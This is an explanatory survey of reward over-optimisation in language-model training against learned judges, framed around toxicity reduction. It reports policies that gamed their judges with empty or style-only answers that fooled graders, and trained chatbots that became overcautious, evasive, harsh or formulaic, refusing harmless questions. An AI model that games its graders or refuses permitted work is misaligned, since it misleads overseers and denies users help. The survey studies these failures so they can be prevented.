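Suppose 1% of a policy's replies contain a flaw that the judge rewards, and each update raises the odds of the flaw by 5%. The share of replies with the flaw rises to about 10% after 50 updates, 57% after 100, and 94% after 150. Real training is less regular, but the share can similarly seem flat for hundreds of steps and then jump suddenly.

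### A reward model in place of human raters

Researchers had often noticed that too much training against a reward model makes replies worse, but human ratings cost too much for anyone to trace the decline in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

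They then trained a policy with PPO to raise a proxy model's score. The gold model scored the same replies, but its scores did not affect the reward. The prompts were general instructions, so both scores measured overall quality rather than toxicity. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

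R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. Increasing α makes the early gains faster, while increasing β makes the gains fade sooner.

On this curve, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far in d, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, and falls to zero by about 55. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 20.

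In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α was nearly the same for every size, so a larger proxy allowed more training before the gold score declined. Training the proxy on more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it didn't over-optimise sooner.

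### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the judge explains only part of this curve. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality of a reply plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because high scores are partly luck. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but in this model it can't fall, because a higher proxy score always goes with higher average quality.

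Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a change in the text the judge scores. If longer answers are better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. A toxicity judge that gives higher scores to apologies could do similar harm once a policy apologizes in every sentence.

The KL penalty did not prevent any of this. It made the policy stop moving earlier, but the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so the researchers compare the penalty to early stopping. They add that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful if the policy stops near the peak gold score, but developers normally can't see where that is because they only have the proxy.

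The gold model is the design's main convenience but also a weakness, because it's a learned judge built on the same kind of language model as the proxies and might share some of their errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. In a toxicity version of the experiment, a sneer that both judges missed would look like an improvement on both curves.

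More recent work suggests how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the judge, σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

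Because the logarithm grows slowly, training a judge on a hundred times as many comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. The general form of the law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, and a related way of reweighting replies, rather than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't use these KL limits for a PPO or GRPO run.

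Over-optimisation in DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

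### Which mistake the policy finds first

All these curves represent a judge's errors as a single quantity. A real judge has many separate flaws, and a developer would like to know in advance which one the policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues studied this with judges that accepted or rejected a policy's mathematical answers by comparing them with the correct ones. They collected 14 kinds of worthless answer that sometimes fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

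They call the rate at which a judge accepts such an answer its false-positive rate, because "positive" in their setting means "correct". With a toxicity judge, "positive" usually means "toxic", so the equivalent error is a false negative. The term "wrong-acceptance rate" covers both cases, since in each the judge accepts a bad output and the policy is rewarded for it.

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes wrongly accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, multiplied by the judge's wrong-acceptance rate for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards at each step.

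To illustrate this for toxicity with invented numbers, suppose a policy writes 256 replies per step. Open insults make up 5% of them, and the judge passes 2% of those, which gives 0.26 undeserved rewards per step. Veiled sneers make up only 1% of replies, but the judge passes 90% of them, which gives 2.3 undeserved rewards per step. The sneers receive nine times as many rewards as the insults, although the policy writes them a fifth as often. The judge might pass every insult in Latin, but if the policy writes only one in 10,000 replies, such insults receive about 0.03 rewards per step and are unlikely to spread.

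The policy in the experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The unmodified model produced the worthless patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers taught it to produce them by adding examples to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In most runs, they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Three control runs without these examples showed no exploitation.

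The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, and a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. In 12 runs the policy exploited its judge, meaning that wrongly accepted answers of one pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points and were still that high at the next check. The first pattern to show this rise had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the highest wrong-acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

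These 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs started from just three fine-tuned versions of the policy. Exposure also had a smaller lead in predicting which patterns the policy would exploit at all. It scored 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the wrong-acceptance rate alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Examining only the judge would already produce a good list of dangerous flaws, but would often rank the wrong one first.

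Six later runs are a cleaner test. Each had its own starting version, and the researchers seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows two of these runs.

| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Wrong-acceptance rate | Expected undeserved rewards per step | Exploited from step |
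|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim to have a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, within a range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training. With the 7B judge, this was the more frequent pattern, although the judge accepted it less often. With the mathematics judge, it was the less frequent pattern, which the judge accepted more often.

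The timing also fits a slow accumulation of rewards. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before exploitation began, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until it began.

Exposure explains less about the rest of the run. In the first example in the table, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end of training, and a similar replacement happened in two of the other five runs. Once a policy answers nearly every problem with "{", the judge's average acceptance rate in a group is close to its rate for "{", so that answer no longer earns an advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often still earns one, provided the policy hasn't stopped producing it. Long training therefore seems to favor the patterns that the judge most often wrongly accepts, even if they are rare at first.

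A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how easily it could be fooled. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier, a DeepSeek model with extra training in checking answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original model. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three.

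### Hard prompts

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved just once or twice in eight attempts. This happened in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with seeded patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. An expected 1.9 undeserved rewards per step could be enough for exploitation on hard problems, while patterns that earned as many as 9.4 per step stayed rare on easy ones.

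GRPO's advantage calculation explains at least the direction of this result, because it gives a passing reply a larger advantage when few replies in its group pass. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one to an easy problem. The judges accepted worthless answers at the same rate, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems.

The gap is wider once rejected attempts count too. If a judge accepts a pattern at rate a and accepts a share q of all answers in the group, the average advantage of using the pattern is proportional to

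(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the judge accepts a pattern 70% of the time, the formula gives 1.25 on hard prompts, where 20% of all answers pass. On easy prompts, where 65% pass, it gives only 0.10, so the policy gains almost nothing from the trick. A pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time gets 0.25 on the hard prompts and −0.73 on the easy ones, where training would suppress it. This seems to explain why one run went against the exposure ranking. The predicted winner, a fake system message, never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, but also accepted 26% of answers in general.

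Lyu and colleagues calculate that even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer would count about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

In toxicity training, a prompt that nearly always provokes an abusive reply is the natural counterpart of a hard problem, but this is only an analogy. The experiments used one 1.5B policy, whole-number answers, known patterns that the researchers had planted, and no KL penalty. A larger policy could find tricks that researchers don't already know about.

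### Accidents in other training runs

Policies also find exploits that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a policy learning to answer reasoning questions collapsed. Its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Instead of answering the questions, it wrote openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting these as correct, although it had the right answer for comparison.

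When the researchers tested such strings on other judges, many had the same flaw. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 only 0.5%. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted a blank space 77% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones.

A collapse like this is easy to spot, because anyone who reads a few replies will notice that they contain no answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an exploit that looked like progress. Qwen3-4B was trained to answer factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions not used in training, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more.

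The model had learned a style. Its replies had grown longer and acquired headings, bullet points, bold type and invented sections labeled "Key context". On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the replies correct, but only 6.7% of all replies contained the reference answer. Before training, 8.0% had contained it. About 85% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted did not include the reference answer. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" answers, but the table shows that it is a share of all of them. The post doesn't explain why the sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%.)

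To check that the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat the replies of several models without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting model's score rose by 10 points on SimpleQA but fell by 4 on HotpotQA, and it fell slightly on both when GPT-5 did the reformatting. So the judge did reward formatting, and the exploiting model had already gained most, though perhaps not all, of what formatting could add to its score. Grading the replies again with GPT-4o would not have exposed the mistake, because its scores for the same SimpleQA replies stayed between 32% and 34% over five gradings.

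This was one run out of 16. The other three models, trained on the same data with the same judge, showed nothing unusual, and neither did Qwen3-4B when the training data included other tasks. A single run without exploitation is therefore little evidence that a judge can't be exploited.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used a task closer to ordinary chat, training a 3B model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same 3B model, compared each prediction with the real reply for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. They chose these two criteria because scores on them agreed better with human ratings than scores for style or intention did.

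The judge's reward rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy could write out its reasoning first. The policy also assigned much lower probability to what people had really said, especially in the version with reasoning. A narrower range of replies after training might explain that drop, but it less easily explains the results of a human comparison. Two annotators chose between the model's reply and the real one without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons. The models trained against the judge won none, and their replies were long, repetitive and excessively polite.

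### Repairs and new exploits

To stop their type of judge from accepting empty openers, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted empty openers, even ones that had not appeared in training. On one of the harder sets, however, the larger of the two judges still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time. The smaller one agreed with human graders about as well as the best of the other judges did, so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

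A test like this uses a fixed list of strings, but a policy in training is scored on whatever it writes, and closing one loophole can leave another as the best remaining option. Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue model repeated earlier turns word for word, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. After they filtered out some of the simpler tricks and made the reward account for length, the policy found others. They don't report how much each fix helped. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

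Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of a repair more directly by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later. When it blocked the pattern with the highest wrong-acceptance rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited first, nothing changed. Predictions based on exposure were correct for the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs. A developer who repairs a judge's most glaring flaw may therefore see no benefit if the policy was going to exploit a different one. However, these judges had many flaws and the policy had learned 14 tricks in advance, so a repair might help much more when a judge has only one or two serious flaws.

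To fix the judge, Su replaced its long instructions with a five-line prompt and removed the randomness from its answers. Su has seen no exploitation since, in many more runs. But the old judge had failed in only one of 16 runs. If the new one were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in another 16 runs. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on the number of new runs, which Su's post doesn't include.

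### A hate-speech classifier as the reward

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write prompts that would draw toxic replies from chatbots, so that developers could find and fix weaknesses. Unlike in training to reduce toxicity, the prompt-writing model received more reward when a classifier gave the chatbot's reply a higher toxicity score.

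In one comparison, the classifier was a RoBERTa model trained to detect hate speech, and the chatbot was Llama-2-7b-chat. The generator learned to elicit harmless replies that the classifier scored as toxic. In the four examples the paper prints, the chatbot refused every request, yet the classifier gave its refusals toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same refusals at 0.02 or less. The classifier may have reacted to words that the refusals repeated from the requests, including words for violence and the names of groups.

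Lee and colleagues report that using Llama Guard as the judge reduced the problem, and the generator then found prompts that the chatbot actually answered. They also used Llama Guard to measure the success of that version, so the results would not reveal Llama Guard's own mistakes. Many of the printed examples concern drugs or fraud, which is harmful content but not toxicity in the narrow sense.

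False alarms earned a reward here, but in toxicity reduction they bring a penalty. If a chatbot trained against this RoBERTa classifier quoted part of a hateful request while refusing it, the refusal would receive a penalty, and the chatbot could learn to avoid the quoted words needlessly.

### Sneers compete with courteous replies

The arithmetic of exposure and advantage should apply to any judge that supplies GRPO with rewards, but it helps that good answers are easier to produce in toxicity reduction than in hard mathematics. A small model often can't solve a hard problem, so an exploit may be its only way to earn reward. Nearly any chatbot can write a courteous reply, even to a rude message, so a sneer that the judge misses has to compete with courteous replies that also pass.

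Suppose a policy answers a provocative prompt eight times, with four courteous replies, two veiled sneers and two open insults, and the judge rejects only the insults. Each of the six passing replies gets an advantage of 0.54 and each insult gets −1.62. If training removes the insults and leaves the balance between the other replies unchanged, sneers rise from 25% of all replies to 33%, even though they get the same advantage as courteous replies. Toxicity as measured by the judge falls from 25% to zero, while the true share of toxic replies falls only from 50% to 33%.

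Sneers would crowd out courteous replies as well only if they earned a higher reward. That could happen with a judge that returns a continuous score. A courteous reply that mentions the user's sexuality might get a toxicity score of 0.30 because of the judge's bias about identity terms, while a sneer without such words gets 0.05. It could also happen if a second term in the reward favors wit or brevity. On prompts where neither applies, the judge's misses would keep training from removing the sneers that the policy already writes, but would not make them much more common.

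Nobody would need to plant these flaws. A mathematics model hardly ever answers with a lone bracket, but chatbots learn from web text that is full of sarcasm, so they could sneer often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. Sneers could also be very rare in a chatbot that has already had a lot of training in politeness. None of the experiments above measured how often chatbots sneer at the start, or compared a toxicity judge's scores for sneers and courteous replies to the same provocative prompts. Researchers could do both before reinforcement learning starts by sampling a few thousand replies and having people label them.

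## Refusals, stock phrases and avoided subjects

A policy can become less toxic and still fail its users by refusing too much, relying on stock phrases or avoiding harmless subjects.

### A guard model as the only reward

The clearest measurements come from a training experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. It concerns harmful requests in general, not toxicity alone. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a chatbot that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first ("thinking" mode). The judge was the 4B version of Qwen3Guard. In the simpler of two reward schemes, the reward for a prompt x, thinking text t and final reply y was

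r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard labels both t and y safe, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts were all harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, some stated plainly and some disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The training algorithm, GSPO, compares each reply with the others in its group, as the related GRPO does, so the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. The team therefore had Qwen3-4B write eight replies to each prompt and dropped every prompt on which all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. That left 13,700 training samples with thinking and 6,700 without.

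The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The team graded the policy with two judges other than the one used to train it: Qwen3-235B, a much larger chatbot, and WildGuard, a guard model released with the dataset of the same name. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. The table gives the results for both reward schemes as percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 rates the model's answers above those of a reference model, and the last three columns show scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

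| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
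| Thinking | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard as the only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. Refusing a harmful request is often right, so a high refusal rate on this test set isn't bad in itself. The report doesn't split the rate between harmful and benign prompts, but we can calculate a lower bound for the benign ones. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, only about 75 replies in direct mode were not refusals. Even if all of those answered benign prompts, the policy refused about 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about half.

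This barely shows in the other columns. Mathematics and direct-mode science scores stayed about the same, and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one or two points. A developer who looked only at the two safety scores and the usual capability tests would have thought the training had gone very well.

### Why refusals spread

The Qwen team warned that optimising for safety alone could teach a model to refuse every query. They did not examine why training favoured refusals over other safe replies, such as answering a request for a hoax article by explaining why the hoax is false. A likely explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that refusals had high exposure, meaning the frequency of an output multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues defined exposure for outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, but it should also predict how correctly accepted replies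 spread. Before training, Qwen3-4B already refused 12.9% of the time in direct mode, and a guard model is unlikely to label a refusal unsafe. By comparison, the tricks in Lyu's two-pattern runs made up about 1% to 3% of the policy's answers.

Training also favors refusals more strongly as it progresses. Suppose the guard passes 99% of refusals and 80% of careful attempts at a useful answer. When half of the replies in a group pass, the advantage formula from the mathematics experiments, (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)), gives 0.98 for refusals and 0.60 for careful answers, so training reinforces both. Once 90% of replies pass, refusals still get 0.30 but careful answers get −0.33. Training then starts to remove the useful replies, even though the guard passes most of them, because they pass less often than refusals.

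A KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this, because the penalty is small when training makes an already common behavior more common. If refusals were spread evenly over prompts and kept their wording, raising them from 12.9% to 96.6% would add about 1.8 units of KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that subtracts 0.18 from the reward, while the share of safe replies rises by 0.35 to 0.52, depending on which second judge one trusts. A weight of 0.3 would subtract 0.55, which is more than that gain, but it would also hinder the removal of unsafe replies.

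The same should apply to toxicity. When a user is rude, a witty or frank reply may get a bad score, but "I can't continue this conversation" will never count as an insult, and most chatbots already write something like it sometimes.

### Paying for useful replies

The team's second scheme, the hybrid reward, added a score from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a preference-trained reward model that rates how helpful a reply is. Qwen3Guard also reports whether a reply is a refusal, and the reward uses that label too. With W for the helpfulness score, the rules are:

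- if the thinking text or the reply is unsafe, the reward is the smaller of −10 and W;
- if the reply is a refusal, the reward is the smaller of −5 and W;
- otherwise, the reward is W.

A refusal therefore normally receives a higher reward than an unsafe reply and a lower one than a safe answer of reasonable quality. Training can reinforce refusals while most other replies are unsafe, then suppress them as useful answers become more common. Suppose a group of eight contains four unsafe replies at −10, three refusals at −5 and one useful answer with a helpfulness score of 2. The average is about −6.6, so training reinforces the refusals, though far less than the useful answer. Later, a group might contain six useful answers and two refusals with the same scores. The average is then 0.25, so training suppresses the refusals.

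The hybrid policy refused less often than the original model in direct mode (5.3% against 12.9%) and about as often in thinking mode (6.2% against 6.5%). GPT-4.1 also preferred the hybrid policy's answers slightly more often. These changes came from the reward, since the training prompts were still only harmful requests. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty for refusals or the helpfulness score contributed more, because the scheme added both at once.

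Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the hybrid policy's direct replies as unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the policy that refused nearly everything. In thinking mode, the GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2, which seems hard to square with the team's statement that the model retained high general capability. Without margins of error, it's hard to tell how much of that drop is noise.

The two second judges, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, disagree about how safe the hybrid policy is. After training, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the policy's direct-mode replies safe, 11.6 points more than Qwen3-235B did. This gap is not evidence that the policy hacked its reward by learning to fool guard models, because WildGuard was already the more lenient judge before training. The gap shrank during training, from 17.2 points to 11.6 in direct mode and from 15.2 to 14.0 in thinking mode.

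WildGuard had passed most of the replies that Qwen3-235B still called unsafe after training. This doesn't prove that WildGuard missed unsafe replies, because these may just be borderline replies that a strict judge would label unsafe. Human raters could settle this, but the experiment had none. Qwen3-235B also isn't a fully independent check, since a closely related model helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

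### Harsh replies and stock phrases

Researchers at Anthropic had described milder versions of the problem some years earlier. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot without human labels for harmfulness. A language model compared pairs of replies according to written principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. A reward model then learned from these comparisons, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, and supplied the reward.

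When training went on too long, some policies became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. Others added the same comforting language, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to such prompts. One printed reply to the question of whether white people are superior to other races correctly says no and explains that the idea is false and harmful. It then assures the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and offers to listen if they want to talk.

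Nothing in that reply is toxic, and a reader who saw it once might find it overdone but well meant. The fault only becomes obvious when the same sentences appear in the reply to every difficult question. A judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect this repetition. If a kind sentence raises the score of one reply, it will usually raise the score of the next, so nothing in the reward discourages the policy from overusing it.

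Harsh replies are the more worrying result for toxicity, because training then produces some of the behavior that the judge is supposed to remove. A judge that rewards strong condemnation of bad requests can train the policy to be rude to the people who make them, including some who only asked a clumsy question.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive replies. They also drew a principle at random from a set of 16 for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using the same principle throughout. With a single principle, any quirk in its wording would affect every label.

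Their other remedy was to make the labels less confident. When the comparing model reasoned before it chose, it nearly always assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This kind of reward model learns to score two replies log(p / (1 − p)) apart, where p is the labeled probability that one is better. A 99% preference produces a difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference produces only 0.41. The reward model still learns which reply is better, but an emphatic reply no longer scores far higher than a sensible one. A range of 20% to 80%, which allows a difference of up to 1.39, helped only slightly.

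The researchers judged from their own reading that these remedies improved the replies. The paper gives no count of harsh or formulaic replies before and after, so it's hard to say how much each remedy helped.

Anthropic's previous chatbots often met sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable question they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper also traces this problem to the human raters, who had been choosing the more harmless reply, which probably trained the reward model to favor evasion. For the new tests, the researchers told raters to prefer a reply that explained its objections if both replies were equally harmless. Under that instruction, the older type of chatbot's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because the chatbot was becoming more evasive.

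### From a preference for immortality to a support hotline

A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), came closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers replaced the list of principles with roughly one, "do what's best for humanity". They trained one reward model on 97,706 comparisons made according to this principle, and another on the same comparisons plus 97,706 human judgments of helpfulness. They then used each reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy for 500 steps, starting from the same partly trained helpful chatbot and using the same prompts.

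The policy trained without the helpfulness data seemed at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. It began many replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". The paper tracks its answers when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power. At the start it picked immortality and gave reasons. After 100 steps it still did, but added that both were fantasies. After 250 steps it said it couldn't answer questions about preferences. After 500 it recommended talking to family or mental health professionals and offered to find counseling resources. Asked what it would do if invisible for a day in a high school, it eventually offered support hotlines.

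Kundu and colleagues suspect that the missing helpfulness data was the main cause. The other policy, which was trained with that data, did not become evasive, and this supports their view. But the two policies also differed in their labels. When Kundu and colleagues added the helpfulness data, which had yes-or-no labels, they converted the other labels from probabilities to the same form. This change seems unlikely to explain why the second policy did better, because harder labels had given worse results in *Constitutional AI*, at least when the comparing model did not reason first.

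Half of the training prompts in both runs were ordinary requests for help, but this was not enough to keep the first policy useful. Its judge had learned only what was good for humanity, and a referral to a qualified professional apparently scored well by that standard, whatever the question.

The two measures of harmfulness also disagreed. A model trained to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored the evasive policy as steadily less harmful throughout training. By the end, it scored that policy as the least harmful of the three in the study. Crowdworkers who compared replies found the policy less and less helpful. They eventually rated it worse on harmlessness too, because the researchers had told them to mark down evasion when both replies were harmless. Only the crowdworkers' comparisons, which counted evasion as a fault, showed that training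 had gone on too long.

### Different rewards for different prompts

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) handle the problem with TARS, a training method that scores harmful and harmless prompts differently. They used GRPO to train a 1.5B Qwen model that reasons before it answers. As with Qwen3Guard, the subject is harmful content in general, but the safety judge's categories include harassment and hate.

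For harmful prompts, the judge is a moderation service that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in each category, where higher means more harmful. If every score is below 0.1, the answer gets a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the highest score, so an answer with 0.30 for violence and 0.02 for harassment gets 0.70. For harmless prompts, a preference-trained reward model scores how well the answer does the task. In both cases, an answer in the wrong format gets no reward.

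The researchers introduced the 0.1 threshold to leave the policy more room to explore. It also gives all perfectly civil answers the same reward, so GRPO doesn't magnify trivial differences between them.

In early runs with only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The policy then refused harmless questions too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one version reasoned that instructions might be risky and declined to give any, but told the user that football was a fun and valuable sport. Another version wrote no reasoning and apologized that it couldn't assist.

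The second version's earlier round of fine-tuning included some examples with empty reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only on harmful prompts reverts to the shortest reasoning it saw in that earlier round. This fits the explanation based on exposure, because the policy had already learned the shortcut and the judge did not penalize it.

Adding harmless prompts with their own reward kept the reasoning long and reduced refusals. Some of these prompts only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to set up an obviously fictional parody account. The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% of a total of 2,000. With more harmful prompts, the policy resisted attacks better but refused more harmless requests and reasoned less. No setting gave both the best resistance to attacks and the fewest refusals of harmless requests.

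When they used the general preference reward on harmful prompts instead of the safety reward, they found a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, over a narrower range. The separate safety reward therefore mainly gives developers more control over the trade-off rather than removing it.

Under the split scheme, refusing a harmful prompt or changing the subject still earns the full reward, so the method relies on habits from harmless prompts carrying over to harmful ones. Someone must also sort the prompts into harmful and harmless in advance, which is easy when they come from labeled datasets but would often be awkward for toxicity. For example, "Explain compound interest to me, you useless machine" is both an insult and a reasonable question, and the policy should answer the question.

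### How false alarms teach avoidance

In the cases so far, the judges were mostly right about the replies they passed. False alarms can also make a policy less useful, by penalizing it for mentioning a harmless subject.

For example, a user might ask for help with a wedding speech for two men, and the policy might write eight friendly drafts, four of which call the couple gay. A judge that is biased against the word "gay" might give those four a toxicity score of 0.30 and the others 0.05. If the reward is one minus the toxicity score, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.825 and their standard deviation is about 0.134, so GRPO gives the drafts that use the word an advantage of about −0.94 and the others about +0.94.

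The policy would get the same advantages if four of its replies were vile and four were civil. Because GRPO magnifies small differences, even a bias of 0.02 would have this effect if the drafts were otherwise identical. In practice, drafts always differ in other ways, and the resulting differences in score would partly mask a small bias. But those differences vary from prompt to prompt, while the bias is always in the same direction.

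If all eight drafts use the word, the penalty cancels out, because each draft is compared only with the others. The bias therefore affects training most when the policy can easily leave the subject out. The policy will probably keep using the word when a user asks directly what it means, but drop it from stories, examples and speeches where it would have been natural. A test made up only of direct questions about the identity could miss this change.

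If a judge gives higher toxicity scores to African-American English, a policy that sometimes replies in that dialect will learn not to, even when the user writes in it. The training may also make the policy worse at predicting text in the dialect, which could reduce how well it understands users who write in it.

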